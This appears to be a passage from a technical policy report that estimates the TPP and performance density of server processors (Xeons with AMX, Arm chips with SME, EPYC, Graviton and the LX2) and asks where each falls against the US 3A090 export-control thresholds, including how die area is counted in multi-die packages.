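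The other vector unit stays available, and Intel encourages programmers to use it. In neural networks, the result of each matrix multiplication usually needs further processing, such as converting 32-bit totals back into 8-bit numbers, and the vector units do this work. Intel tested a program that multiplied a 256-by-192 matrix by a 192-by-256 one and then converted the results. Mixing the vector instructions for one block of results with the AMX instructions for the next improved the running time by 18.5%. The two kinds of unit can therefore work at the same time, though the vector unit in this test was mostly converting numbers, not performing additional matrix multiplications.

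The table shows the effect on the 6980P, assuming that it also has two vector units per core:

| Units counted in each core | Operations per cycle × bit length | TPP at 2.0 GHz | TPP reaches 4,800 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMX only | 16,384 | 4,194 | 2.29 GHz |
| AMX and one vector unit | 17,408 | 4,456 | 2.15 GHz |
| AMX and both vector units | 18,432 | 4,719 | 2.03 GHz |

The middle row is probably the best estimate of what a core can do at once. An exporter who reads the formula literally and adds up every unit would use the last row.

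None of these choices moves the 6980P into the stricter tier at exactly 2.0 GHz, but with both vector units included its TPP is less than 2% below the threshold. The choice matters more for the 72-core 6960P. At its all-core turbo of 3.8 GHz, it has a TPP of 4,483 with AMX alone and 4,763 with one vector unit. Adding the second raises it to 5,043, which is above the threshold, so the chip's tier could depend on whether port five is open.

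### Measured speed against the theoretical peak

Real programs often fall far short of the peak rate. Omori compared AMX with AVX-512 using OpenBLAS, an open-source library of matrix routines. AMX was 11.7 times as fast on one core but only twice as fast on 112 cores. Omori had calculated that AMX should in theory be 16 times as fast, based on 3,482 billion operations per second for an AMX unit at 3.4 GHz and 217 billion for AVX-512.

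These ratios don't directly show how close AMX came to its peak, because the AVX-512 code was probably running below its peak too. If Omori's theoretical figures are right and both versions ran at the same clock speed, AMX reached at most 73% of its peak on one core and 13% on 112 cores. The baseline is somewhat doubtful. Omori credits AVX-512 with 64 operations per cycle, which matches Intel's figure for 32-bit numbers. Two full vector units should manage 128 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, in which case AMX's theoretical peak would be only eight times that of AVX-512 in the same format.

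Omori suspects that clock speed and the quality of the software explain the poor result on 112 cores. Clock speed can't be the main reason. To cut the speedup from 11.7 times to 2 times, AMX code would have to run at about a sixth of the clock speed of AVX-512 code when all the cores are busy. More likely, the library did not divide the work well among so many cores, or the cores were waiting for data. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the AMX speed limit.

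According to Intel, memory access is usually the bottleneck in programs that use AMX. The 6980P has 12 memory channels, which together deliver up to about 845 GB per second with the fastest modules it supports. When a language model writes text for a single user, the processor has to read nearly all of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for every token, or word fragment. In BF16, each weight takes up two bytes and is used for one MAC, which counts as two operations. At 845 GB per second, this allows about 0.85 trillion operations per second, compared with a peak of 262 trillion at the base clock, so the matrix engines would do useful work about 0.3% of the time. Serving many users at once raises this share, because the processor can use each weight for all of them after reading it once.

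In Intel's own tests, reported by 矢澤, replacing standard DDR5 memory with modules that transfer data 37.5% faster made text summarisation with Llama-3 8B, a small language model, 20% to 33% faster. The gain depended on how many requests the processor handled together. ResNet-50 gained only 6%. The faster memory did not change the processor's TPP.

None of this affects the export calculation. CSET says its theoretical figures assume that the chip has enough cooling, all data is already in registers, memory bandwidth is not a bottleneck, and no operation has to wait for the result of another. It considers these assumptions consistent with the rule, even though real programs rarely meet all of them.

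One practical reason to ignore measured speed is that new software can increase it after the chip has left the country. Besides the 18.5% gain from mixing AMX and vector instructions, Intel reports that ResNet-50 can run 17% faster if the program processes several images together in the later layers, where the weights are too large for a core's own caches. Both improvements need only new code. If BIS based TPP on benchmarks, a chip could qualify for export with a slow program and exceed the threshold once the buyer installed a faster one.

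## Arm processors with SME, and server processors with vector units only

An SME unit with 512-bit vectors can do as much matrix arithmetic per clock cycle as the AMX unit in a Xeon core. An Arm chip can still have a much lower TPP than a Xeon with the same number of cores, because several Arm cores may share one SME unit and chip designers can choose narrower vectors. The main Arm processors in US cloud data centres seem to have no SME, and AMD's EPYC server processors have no matrix engine, so the TPP of both comes from their vector units.

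### The rate of one SME unit

The basic SME instruction computes an outer product. It multiplies every number in a column of one matrix by every number in a row of the other and adds the products to a grid of running totals. Repeating this for each column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second multiplies the two matrices. Xiu (2024), in *Arm Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) Introduction*, lists the other main parts of the design, including storage for the grids, which Arm calls tiles, and a "streaming" mode for vector work.

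According to the University of Jena's *Scalable Matrix Extension*, the benefit of an outer product is that it performs more operations per register bit than an ordinary vector instruction. If two registers hold 16 numbers each, a vector instruction multiplies them in pairs to get 16 products, while an outer product multiplies every number in one register by every number in the other to get 256.

A 512-bit register holds sixteen 32-bit numbers, so an FP32 outer product performs 16 × 16 = 256 MACs. With shorter inputs, the grid still has 256 totals of 32 bits each, but the unit adds several products to each one. Arm's *SME2 INT8 MOPA for matmul* explains that in INT8 the unit treats each register as a 16-by-4 matrix. Each total then receives four products, so one instruction performs 256 × 4 = 1,024 MACs.

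| Input format | Totals in the grid | Products added to each total | MACs per instruction | Operations × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 8,192 |
| FP32 | 256 | 1 | 256 | 16,384 |
| BF16 or FP16 | 256 | 2 | 512 | 16,384 |
| INT8 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

A unit that starts one outer product per cycle therefore contributes up to 16.384 to the chip's TPP for every GHz, the same as an AMX unit. For a whole chip:

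TPP = SME units × clock speed in GHz × 16.384

The constant applies only to 512-bit vectors. Halving the vector length halves both sides of the grid, so the unit performs a quarter as many operations per cycle. For a vector length of V bits, operations × bit length is V²/16 per cycle, or 4,096 for 256-bit vectors and 1,024 for 128-bit ones. The vector width on a data sheet may not be the right value for V, because a core has to enter streaming mode to use SME. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* that this mode typically has longer vectors than the ordinary one.

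One outer product per cycle is also an assumption, and it doesn't hold for every format on every chip. In *Hello SME!*, Remke and Breuer (2024) tested Apple's M4, the first publicly available chip with SME, in an iPad Pro. They measured 2.009 TFLOPS in FP32 and 4.017 TOPS in INT8 from a single performance core. An INT8 instruction performs four times as many operations as an FP32 one, yet the INT8 rate was only twice as high. The unit probably starts an FP32 outer product every cycle but an INT8 one only every second cycle. Its TPP is then about 64 in FP32 and 32 in INT8. The US rule uses the higher TPP, so an analyst who chose the INT8 rate because it is higher would get half the correct TPP.

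To reach these speeds, a program has to keep four tiles in use. When Remke and Breuer used only one, the FP32 rate fell to a quarter, because the unit takes four cycles to finish each outer product. As with AMX, this latency does not reduce the theoretical peak.

### Counting units instead of cores

The M4 has four performance cores and six efficiency cores, and every one of them can issue SME instructions. If each had its own unit, four threads on the performance cores should be about four times as fast as one. Remke and Breuer found that they were slightly slower:

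| Threads | FP32 rate with SME (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.010 |
| 4 | 1.983 |
| 5 | 2.338 |

A fifth thread ran on an efficiency core and added roughly the 0.357 TFLOPS that such a core reaches alone. Further threads added nothing. By contrast, the throughput of ordinary vector code rose from 0.113 TFLOPS on one thread to 0.395 on four. Remke and Breuer concluded that the chip has two SME units, a fast one for the performance cores and a slower one for the efficiency cores.

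The two units together have a TPP of about 76 in FP32. Multiplying the single-core rates by the number of cores would wrongly give 326, more than four times as much.

Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern on the larger M4 Pro. Its INT8 rate doubled from 4.01 TOPS with one thread to 8.02 with two, then levelled off at 8.375 with more threads. They inferred that the chip has a fast unit for each of its two clusters of performance cores and a slower one for the efficiency cores. *Fast matrix multiplication* (2026) also describes one unit per five-core performance cluster. *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that all eight cores of MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, a phone chip, share a single unit. None of these is a data-centre chip, and the M4 Pro's TPP is only about 134.

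Sharing makes sense for devices like these. XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* argues that several threads are unlikely to need matrix hardware heavily at once, and that a shared unit offers more throughput when a program does need it. For a server chip, the choice between shared and per-core units could decide whether the chip reaches the export thresholds. A processor with 128 cores at 3 GHz has a TPP of 6,291 if every core has a 512-bit unit that starts one outer product per cycle, but 786 if each group of eight cores shares one. A statement that a chip "supports SME" doesn't show which figure applies.

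Whether cores share an SME unit also affects whether to add the vector units' throughput to the total. In one of Chen and Chen's tests, two threads using SME reached 2.92 TFLOPS in FP16 and eight threads using ordinary vector instructions reached 1.85. All ten together reached 4.27, or 90% of the sum. Cores that were not using an SME unit were free to do vector arithmetic, so it seems fair to count both kinds of hardware toward the theoretical maximum. The case for counting both is weaker when each core has its own SME unit, because a core in streaming mode can run only the streaming versions of vector instructions. These may be slower than the ordinary ones, and on the M4 they were much slower.

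### Arm server processors without SME

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, designs its own Arm processors, called Graviton. Amazon says the newest, Graviton5, has 192 cores and has been generally available since June 2026. Classmethod's *EC2 M9g instances (Graviton5) are now GA* lists the features that the chip reports to the operating system. They include SVE2, the second version of Arm's vector extension, and two sets of machine learning instructions, bf16 and i8mm. Only three features are new since Graviton4, and none of them is SME. AWS's *Runtime Feature Detection on Graviton*, a table that seems to cover the generations before Graviton5, leaves the rows for SME and SME2 blank. It is therefore very likely that no Graviton has a matrix engine.

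Graviton5 uses Neoverse V3, a core that Arm designs and licenses to chip makers. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 uses the same core, according to TechInsights' *Arm Neoverse V3 Heads to the Clouds in AWS Graviton5* (2026), so it probably lacks SME too. Arm's own server chip, the AGI CPU, probably lacks it as well, since Arm's compiler-settings guide, *Find specific Neoverse features*, treats the chip as a variant of the V3 with 128-bit vectors.

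Nvidia's Grace has 72 cores of the older Neoverse V2 design. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026), a comparison of processors for scientific computing, mentions its SVE2 support but does not mention SME. This omission is weaker evidence that the V2 lacks SME than a feature list would be, but it would be odd for Arm to have put a matrix engine in the V2 and left it out of the V3.

No US company therefore appears to sell an Arm server processor with SME, but this evidence does not cover Nvidia's newer Vera. It also does not cover MONAKA and MONAKA-X from the Japanese company Fujitsu. If any of these processors had a full-rate 512-bit SME unit in every core, 98 cores at 3 GHz would be enough to reach a TPP of 4,800.

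### Huawei's Kunpeng and the LX2

The two confirmed server processors with SME are both in China. One is a recent version of Huawei's Kunpeng 920, the 72F8, which Chen and Chen used to run language models. They list one SME unit for each CPU core, but describe the chip only as a "server-class multi-core CPU", without a core count or clock speed. Its TPP therefore has to remain a function of the number of units:

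| Clock speed | TPP per unit | Units needed for a TPP of 2,400 | Units needed for a TPP of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 GHz | 32.8 | 74 | 147 |
| 2.5 GHz | 41.0 | 59 | 118 |
| 3.0 GHz | 49.2 | 49 | 98 |

These figures assume 512-bit vectors and one outer product per cycle. With 256-bit vectors, a chip would need about four times as many units.

The LX2 is the processor in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that took first place in the 2026 Top500 ranking. LineShine has no GPUs, and each of its 22,680 nodes contains two LX2s. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on the machine, confirms that each of the LX2's 304 cores has its own vector and matrix hardware. The chip runs at 1.55 GHz, according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list*. Its developers are undisclosed, though one analyst firm has attributed it to Huawei.

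With 304 units at 1.55 GHz, the formula gives a TPP of 7,720. The LX2 also has published rates, so it is a good test of the method. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives the floating-point rates per chip, and Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* gives 960 TOPS for INT8. (Dongarra's INT8 figure of 1,920 TOPS for a node with two chips agrees.)

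| Format | Published rate per chip | TPP | Outer products per cycle implied at 1.55 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 TFLOPS | 3,859 | 1 |
| FP32 | 120.6 TFLOPS | 3,859 | 0.5 |
| FP16 | 241.2 TFLOPS | 3,859 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | 960 TOPS | 7,680 | 1 |

The INT8 result is within 1% of the formula, but the other formats give only half as much. In FP64 this is because the grid is smaller, while in FP32 and FP16 the unit seems to start an outer product only every second cycle. The M4, by contrast, runs at full speed in FP32 and half speed in INT8. An exporter of an SME chip therefore can't assume that any one format gives the highest TPP. On the LX2, the choice of format determines the tier, since the FP16 rate gives a TPP below 4,800 and the INT8 rate gives one far above it.

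Clock speed, by contrast, hardly matters. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.6 GHz instead of 1.55, which would raise the TPP to 7,969. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), which used a pilot system, gives only a minimum of 1.3 GHz for the units. Even at 1.3 GHz, 304 units would have a TPP of 6,475, and the TPP would fall below 4,800 only if the chip ran below 0.97 GHz.

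As with AMX, real programs may get little of this speed. Wang and colleagues adapted an earthquake-wave simulation that spends much of its time multiplying many small matrices. Its common setting uses 5-by-5 matrices, which fill only part of a 16-by-16 tile, and adding SME made the whole simulation 5% faster. With 8-by-8 matrices, it ran 26% faster. With 16-by-16 matrices, which fill the tile, it ran 5.9 times as fast, although part of that gain came from replacing an inefficient general-purpose routine.

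### Processors with vector units only

For ordinary vector instructions, as for the Xeon's AVX-512 units, operations × bit length equals twice the number of input bits a core can process per cycle.

Graviton3, an older AWS chip, has 64 cores, each with two 256-bit vector units, according to *Graviton3 Debuts Neoverse V1* (Wheeler, 2022). Each core therefore processes 512 bits per cycle, which counts as 1,024 toward TPP because a multiply-add is two operations. AWS lists only one clock speed, 2.6 GHz, with no turbo, so the TPP is 64 × 2.6 × 1.024 = 170.

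This figure may be half the true value, because of the i8mm instructions. They use the ordinary vector registers but multiply a 2-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-2 matrix in each 128-bit section. That takes 32 MACs, while a normal INT8 instruction performs 16. If Graviton3 can run i8mm instructions at full speed, its TPP is 341. Not every chip can run such instructions at full speed. On the M4, Remke and Breuer measured only 0.067 TFLOPS from a BF16 matrix instruction of this kind, compared with 0.220 from normal FP16 vector arithmetic.

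This uncertainty doesn't change Graviton3's export class, and probably doesn't change Graviton5's. If a Graviton5 core does as much per cycle as a Graviton3 core, the 192-core chip would have to run at 8.1 GHz to reach even the lowest TPP threshold, 1,600. Even if i8mm doubles that rate, the chip would still have to run at 4.1 GHz.

AMD's EPYC 9965 comes closer because it combines 192 cores with wider vectors. Each core has two 512-bit pipes for MACs, the same width as in the Xeons, and contributes 2,048 per cycle. At the base clock of 2.25 GHz, the chip has a TPP of 885. Running every core at the maximum boost of 3.7 GHz would give 1,455, which is probably more than the chip could reach with all its cores busy. It would need 4.07 GHz to reach 1,600 and 6.1 GHz to reach 2,400.

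The number of pipes matters more than the clock speed here. A chip with four 512-bit MAC pipes per core would have a TPP of 1,769 even at 2.25 GHz. Pipes that can only add would not count toward TPP. CSET's list of CPUs that appeared to exceed the thresholds is consistent with the lower figures. It consisted of Intel Xeons, three Tachyum models and Tesla's D1, with no AMD processors.

The table sets these chips beside the ones with matrix engines. Each row counts only the hardware it names.

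| Processor and hardware counted | Cores | Operations × bit length per core per cycle | Clock speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton3, vector units | 64 | 1,024 | 2.6 GHz | 170 |
| Xeon 6980P, vector units | 128 | 2,048 | 2.0–3.2 GHz | 524–839 |
| EPYC 9965, vector units | 192 | 2,048 | 2.25–3.7 GHz | 885–1,455 |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX | 128 | 16,384 | 2.0–3.2 GHz | 4,194–6,711 |
| LX2, SME | 304 | 16,384 | 1.55 GHz | 7,720 |

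A matrix engine performs eight times as many operations per core per cycle as two 512-bit vector units. The EPYC has 50% more cores than the 6980P and higher vector throughput at either end of the clock range, but it would need 1,024 cores to match the Xeon's AMX units at the same clock speed. With AMX disabled, the 6980P would fall below every TPP threshold.

The factor of eight holds for the short number formats that neural networks use. In FP64, which matters more for scientific simulation, Wang and colleagues and *Matrix-PIC* both put the LX2's matrix hardware at about four times the speed of its vector hardware. This is consistent with the smaller grid that SME uses for 64-bit numbers.

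AMD may not stay so far behind on this measure. TechSpot reports that AMD and Intel have agreed on Advanced Compute Extensions (ACE), a common specification for AI arithmetic on x86 processors. XPU.pub considers ACE less capable than Arm's equivalent. A future EPYC's TPP will depend on how fast AMD makes its matrix engine. If the engine in each core matched AMX, a 192-core chip at 2.25 GHz would have a TPP of 7,078.

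## Counting die area in processors built from several dies

Die area affects a data-centre processor's export class only if its TPP is between 1,600 and 4,800. Intel's 64-core Xeon 8592+ is in this range, with a TPP of about 3,041 at its all-core turbo frequency. That puts it in the lower tier if its applicable die area is no more than about 1,900 mm². Its two dies together measure about 1,500 mm². To use that figure, an exporter has to treat the two dies as one chip and know which pieces of silicon in the package to count.

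### A package as one integrated circuit

3A090 controls "integrated circuits", and the TPP formula adds up the processing units on one integrated circuit. If each die counted as a separate circuit, a vendor could avoid the controls by splitting a processor into several dies. Each die in the 8592+ has 32 working cores and a TPP of about 1,520 at the all-core turbo, which is below every TPP threshold.

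The rule's wording strongly supports the opposite reading. A note to 3A090 takes its examples of integrated circuits from a note under 3A001.a, an older entry for general-purpose chips. As printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that note lists "multichip" circuits alongside monolithic ones, which have a single die. The Bureau's current definitions describe a multichip circuit as two or more monolithic circuits bonded to a common substrate. A substrate is a sheet of base material that can carry circuits, which fits the base of a processor package. The note also lists three-dimensional circuits, which consist of dies or layers joined by connections that run through the silicon, so stacking dies instead of placing them side by side makes no difference.

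The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has followed the same approach. In its January 2025 rule, it worried that a customer could order a die just below the transistor limit and have another company build it into "a packaged item that exceeds the performance thresholds". This would get around the rule only if the thresholds applied to the whole package. The transistor count that foundries use to clear a chip also includes all the advanced logic dies in the final package.

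BIS sometimes also calls a bare die an integrated circuit, and the definitions support this. A company that ships loose dies to a packaging plant would presumably classify each die separately, but for a finished Xeon the unit to measure is the package.

### Which pieces of silicon count

The applicable die area covers logic dies made on a non-planar process, but the rule doesn't define "logic die". The most detailed guidance is *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It predates the current version of 3A090, but the definition of applicable die area has not changed since. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that such answers are not binding and advises companies to confirm them with BIS before relying on them.

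| Part of the package | Does its area count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Core dies | Yes, including cache | BIS counts the whole die |
| I/O dies on a non-planar process | Almost certainly | BIS counts every non-planar logic chiplet, but does not mention I/O dies |
| I/O dies on a planar process | No | BIS excludes planar chiplets |
| Active base dies under the cores | Yes, if non-planar | BIS counts every level of stacked logic |
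| Passive bridges and interposers | Probably not | BIS does not mention bridges, and these parts have no transistors |
| High-bandwidth memory | No | BIS treats it as memory, not logic |
| Separate dies that hold only cache | Unclear | BIS does not mention them |

**Core dies.** BIS says that caches count toward die area even though they consist of static random-access memory (SRAM), because the SRAM is part of the logic die and can't be separated from it. The same reasoning covers cores that the vendor has disabled. Intel disables two of the 8592+'s 66 physical cores so that it can use dies with a defect. Those two cores still take up area, but they can't run, so they should add nothing to TPP. A model with fewer active cores on the same dies therefore has a lower performance density as well as a lower TPP.

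**Input/output dies.** An I/O die connects the cores to memory, network cards and other devices. BIS's definition of advanced-node circuits divides them into logic and two kinds of memory. An I/O die is clearly not memory, so it appears to count as logic, though someone could argue otherwise because it does no computing.

Vendors often make I/O dies on an older process than the cores, but only a very old process would be planar. Intel (2026) says it introduced FinFET, its first non-planar design, in 2011. Futurum Research's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape Diamond Rapids CPU Design* (2026) lists every main Intel process from 22 nm to Intel 3 as FinFET-based. The two I/O dies of the 6980P therefore count unless Intel used a process from before 2011 or bought planar dies from another company, both of which seem very unlikely. Dies made on Intel's newest process, 18A, also count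 because it replaces FinFET with another non-planar transistor, one whose gate surrounds the channel.

**Active base dies.** In some processors, including Intel's Clearwater Forest, the core dies sit on top of base dies that also contain working circuits. When logic is stacked on logic, BIS counts every level, so the applicable area can be much larger than the stack's footprint on the package.

**Bridges and interposers.** A silicon bridge is a small strip of silicon under the edges of two neighbouring dies, with wires that carry signals between them. An interposer connects a whole group of dies in the same way. If these parts contain only wires, they have no transistors and so no "transistor architecture". An interposer with working logic built from non-planar transistors would effectively be a base die, and its area should count.

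**Memory stacks.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies inside the processor package. Sapphire Rapids, the fourth Xeon generation, had an HBM option for scientific computing, according to The Next Platform's *Intel “Emerald Rapids” Xeon SPs*. BIS excludes the area of the whole stack, including any logic die at the bottom that controls it. The entry for HBM, 3A090.c, also treats memory permanently attached to such a control circuit as HBM. A Xeon therefore has the same performance density with or without HBM, if its cores and clock speed are the same.

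**Cache-only dies.** Some AMD server processors stack a core die with an extra die that contains only SRAM. Like HBM, the extra die only stores data, but it is also the same kind of cache that BIS counts when it is on the core die. Counting the extra die would lower the density, so the vendor has the stronger interest in counting it. This would matter for AMD only if it added matrix engines.

### Two processors in one server

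Many servers have two processors in separate sockets, but the rule does not add their TPP together. Two 8592+ chips have a combined TPP of about 6,082 at the all-core turbo, well above 4,800. However, 4A090.a covers computers containing integrated circuits, "any of which" meets the limit in 3A090.a, so at least one chip has to reach the stricter tier by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) still describes controlled computers as items that contain such chips.

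A whole circuit board with processors in sockets doesn't fit this wording for a multichip circuit well. The board is a sheet of material that carries chips, but the processors are removable and not bonded to it. Counting boards as multichip circuits would also leave little purpose for 4A090, which has its own category of "electronic assemblies" for boards with chips on them.

BIS has written controls that count several processors together. Entry 4A003.c covers assemblies designed to combine processors so that their total Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. The November 2026 rule on remote access also adds up scores across a data centre, but only for chips already in a controlled class.

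A server whose chips are all in the lower tier can still be subject to export controls. In 2023 the paragraph for such computers, 4A090.b, was empty, but the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to check them against the requirements of the NAC exception and promised to fix the text. Such a server therefore gets much the same treatment as its processors.

### Measured die areas

Vendors know the size of their own dies, and BIS often does too. A notice under NAC must state the chip's performance density. An exporter that didn't design the chip can authorise BIS to ask the designer for this figure, although BIS expects to have it already in most cases. Outsiders have to rely on measurements and estimates.

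The best die area figures for Xeons with AMX come from *Intel Emerald Rapids Backtracks on Chiplets* (Patel, Wong and Cozma, 2023), an analysis of the fourth and fifth generations. These figures include scribe lines, the strips between dies where a saw cuts the wafer apart. TechPowerUp reports totals from the same analysts without scribe lines.

| Largest version of each generation | Dies with scribe lines | Total with scribe lines | Total without |
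|---|---|---|---|
| Sapphire Rapids (fourth) | 4 × 393.88 mm² | 1,576 mm² | 1,510 mm² |
| Emerald Rapids (fifth) | 2 × 763.03 mm² | 1,526 mm² | 1,493 mm² |

The figures without scribe lines are probably closer to die area in the rule's sense, because sawing the dies apart destroys part of each scribe line. The difference is only 2% to 4%, but it could matter near a threshold. Suppose Intel sold an Emerald Rapids chip with 51 active cores and an all-core turbo of 2.9 GHz. Its TPP would be 2,423. Its density would be 1.59 with scribe lines, just below the minimum for the lower tier, and 1.62 without them, just high enough to qualify.

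These are outside estimates, not Intel specifications, and they seem to rest largely on pictures, since Patel and colleagues refer to dies and wafers that Intel had shown publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 5th Gen Xeon Emerald Rapids Pushes Up to 64 Cores* says Intel had released an image of the die, but calls the claim that Emerald Rapids was smaller than its predecessor a rumour.

Pictures can also show the wrong version of a chip. According to Patel and colleagues, Intel redesigned Sapphire Rapids before selling it and reduced its area by 5.7%. The larger version appeared at an Intel event in 2021 and in teardowns of early samples. Measuring that version would give about 1,670 mm² for the four dies, roughly 95 mm² more than the version Intel sold.

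The areas in the table don't apply to every model in a generation, either. Sapphire Rapids also came in a single-die version with up to 32 cores. Patel and colleagues estimate that a wafer holds the same number of these dies as Emerald Rapids dies, which suggests the two dies are about the same size.

Intel does not appear to publish die areas for the newer Granite Rapids generation, which includes the 6980P. The total area matters only if the exporter uses the base clock. At that clock, the 6980P has a TPP of 4,194 and belongs to the lower tier if its five dies total no more than 2,621 mm², or 20.5 mm² per core including each core's share of the I/O dies. The 8592+ uses 23.8 mm² per core, so the 6980P would need about 14% less area per core. This seems likely, because newer processes usually fit the same circuits into less space. Futurum Research lists Granite Rapids under the Intel 3 process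 and Sapphire Rapids under Intel 7, which is three years older. But this is only an inference, and a much larger cache or larger I/O dies could cancel the reduction.

Die area matters less for the other large server processors. AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 has a TPP below 1,600 even at its maximum boost, so 3A090 would not cover it whatever its die area. Clearwater Forest, which Intel sells as Xeon 6+, has only efficiency cores, which lack AMX. Its area would matter only if its vector units alone reached a TPP of 1,600.

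### The Xeon 8592+ in full

The 64-core 8592+ is the top dual-socket model in Phoronix's *Intel Launches 5th Gen Xeon Scalable "Emerald Rapids" Server Processors*. TechInsights' *Intel Emerald Rapids Intel7 Digital Floorplan Quick Look Analysis* confirms that its dies have 33 cores each and use a FinFET process, so the area of both dies counts in full. Its clock speeds are usually given as 1.9 GHz base and 2.9 GHz all-core turbo. If its AMX units work at the same rate as those in fourth-generation Xeons, each core adds 16.384 TPP per GHz.

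| | Base clock (1.9 GHz) | All-core turbo (2.9 GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP (64 × clock speed × 16.384) | 1,992 | 3,041 |
| Density over 1,526 mm² | 1.31 | 1.99 |
| Density over 1,493 mm² | 1.33 | 2.04 |
| Result if 3A090 covers CPUs | Not controlled | Lower tier (3A090.b.1) |

At the base clock, the TPP is high enough for the tests that begin at 1,600, but these also require a density of at least 3.2. To reach that density, the chip's total die area could be no more than 623 mm², which is less than the area of just one of its two dies. Counting both AVX-512 vector units in every core doesn't change the result, because the TPP rises only to 2,241, still below the 2,400 at which the minimum density drops to 1.6.

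At the all-core turbo, the chip is well within the lower tier. It would need more than 1,900 mm² of applicable silicon to leave it, about 375 mm² more than the larger estimate. Only the three bridges between the dies could plausibly add to that estimate. Patel and colleagues found that the circuits connecting the two dies take up 5.8% of the die area, or about 88 mm². The bridges only have to reach from one set of these circuits to the other, so they are very unlikely to cover 375 mm².

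So the class of the 8592+ depends on its clock speed, and the uncertainty about its area hardly matters. The chip enters the lower tier at 2.29 GHz with the smaller area and at 2.33 GHz with the larger one. It would need 4.58 GHz to reach the stricter tier. If an exporter uses the speed limit for AMX code instead of the ordinary all-core turbo, the chip escapes control only if that limit is at least about 20% below the turbo speed.

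### Why CPUs are less dense than GPUs

Even at 2.9 GHz, the 8592+ reaches only about a third of the 5.92 density threshold for the stricter tier, because so much of its silicon is not used for matrix math. Patel and colleagues estimate that cores and caches take up only 63% of the area of Emerald Rapids and 51% of Sapphire Rapids, and the AMX unit is one part of each core.

A GPU shares its control circuits among many more multipliers than a CPU does. It also keeps most of its data in HBM, which BIS excludes from die area, while a CPU relies more on large caches that BIS counts.

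The links between dies can affect density more than the cache does. Intel raised the shared cache from 1.875 MB per core in Sapphire Rapids to 5 MB in Emerald Rapids. The added cache and related circuits take up 1.41 mm² per core, or about 93 mm² across the chip. Without them, the 8592+ would have a density of about 2.12 instead of 1.99. But going from four dies to two cut the links' share of the area from 16.2% to 5.8%. At the same clock speed, the largest Emerald Rapids chip therefore has a density 8% to 10% higher than the largest Sapphire Rapids chip.

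At its all-core turbo, the 6980P has a TPP above 4,800, which puts it in the stricter tier whatever its die area. Intel would have to lower the TPP to move it out, for example by disabling 37 of the 128 cores. That would reduce the TPP to 4,771 and put the chip in the lower tier if its dies measured no more than 2,982 mm².

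## Where the largest server processors fall against the thresholds

The table below applies the formula to ten data-centre chips, on the assumption that 3A090 covers CPUs and that a finished package counts as one chip. The calculation includes only the AMX units for the first five Xeons and only the vector units for the other CPUs. The table gives die areas where good estimates exist and, for the other chips, the area at which the result would change.

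| Processor | Cores | Base / all-core turbo (GHz) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Tier at base clock | Tier at all-core turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8480+ | 56 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 1,835 / 2,753 | 1,510–1,576 | 1.16–1.22 / 1.75–1.82 | None | Lower |
| Xeon Max 9480 | 56 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 1,743 / 2,386 | 1,510–1,576 | 1.11–1.15 / 1.51–1.58 | None | None |
| Xeon 8592+ | 64 | 1.9 / 2.9 | 1,992 / 3,041 | 1,493–1,526 | 1.31–1.33 / 1.99–2.04 | None | Lower |
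| Xeon 6960P | 72 | 2.7 / 3.8 | 3,185 / 4,483 | Unpublished | Unknown | Lower if area is at most 1,990 | Lower if area is at most 2,801 |
| Xeon 6980P | 128 | 2.0 / 3.2 | 4,194 / 6,711 | Unpublished | Unknown | Lower if area is at most 2,621 | Stricter |
| Xeon 6990E+ | 288 | 2.2 / 2.8 | 649 / 826 | Not needed | Not needed | None | None |
| EPYC 9965 | 192 | 2.25 / 3.7* | 885 / 1,455* | Not needed | Not needed | None | None |
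| EPYC 9996 | 256 | 2.55 / 4.1* | 1,337 / 2,150* | Unpublished | Unknown | None | None unless area is at most 671 |
| Graviton3 | 64 | 2.6 | 170 | Not needed | Not needed | None | None |
| Nvidia H200 | GPU | Published rate | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Stricter | Stricter |

*AMD lists no all-core turbo, so these figures use the maximum boost, which Supermicro describes as the highest speed any single core can reach. The resulting TPP is therefore an upper limit.

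The clock speeds for the 8480+ and the Max 9480, both fourth-generation Xeons, are the ones usually given. The area for the Max 9480, the version with HBM, assumes that it uses the same four core dies as the 8480+. The clock speeds for the 6990E+ come from *Data Center Business Strategy*, a set of 2026 slides by Kechichian, the head of Intel's data centre group. The slides list AVX2 instructions for 8-bit arithmetic but no AMX. The 6990E+'s TPP assumes that each core can process two of AVX2's 256-bit vectors per cycle.

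### Reading the table

At the all-core turbo, the 6980P is the only CPU in the table that reaches the stricter tier. At its base clock, it is probably in the lower tier.

The 6960P's position is less certain. If Intel builds it from the same five dies as the 6980P and their total area is between 1,990 and 2,621 mm², the 6960P would fall outside both tiers at its base clock, while the 6980P would fall in the lower one.

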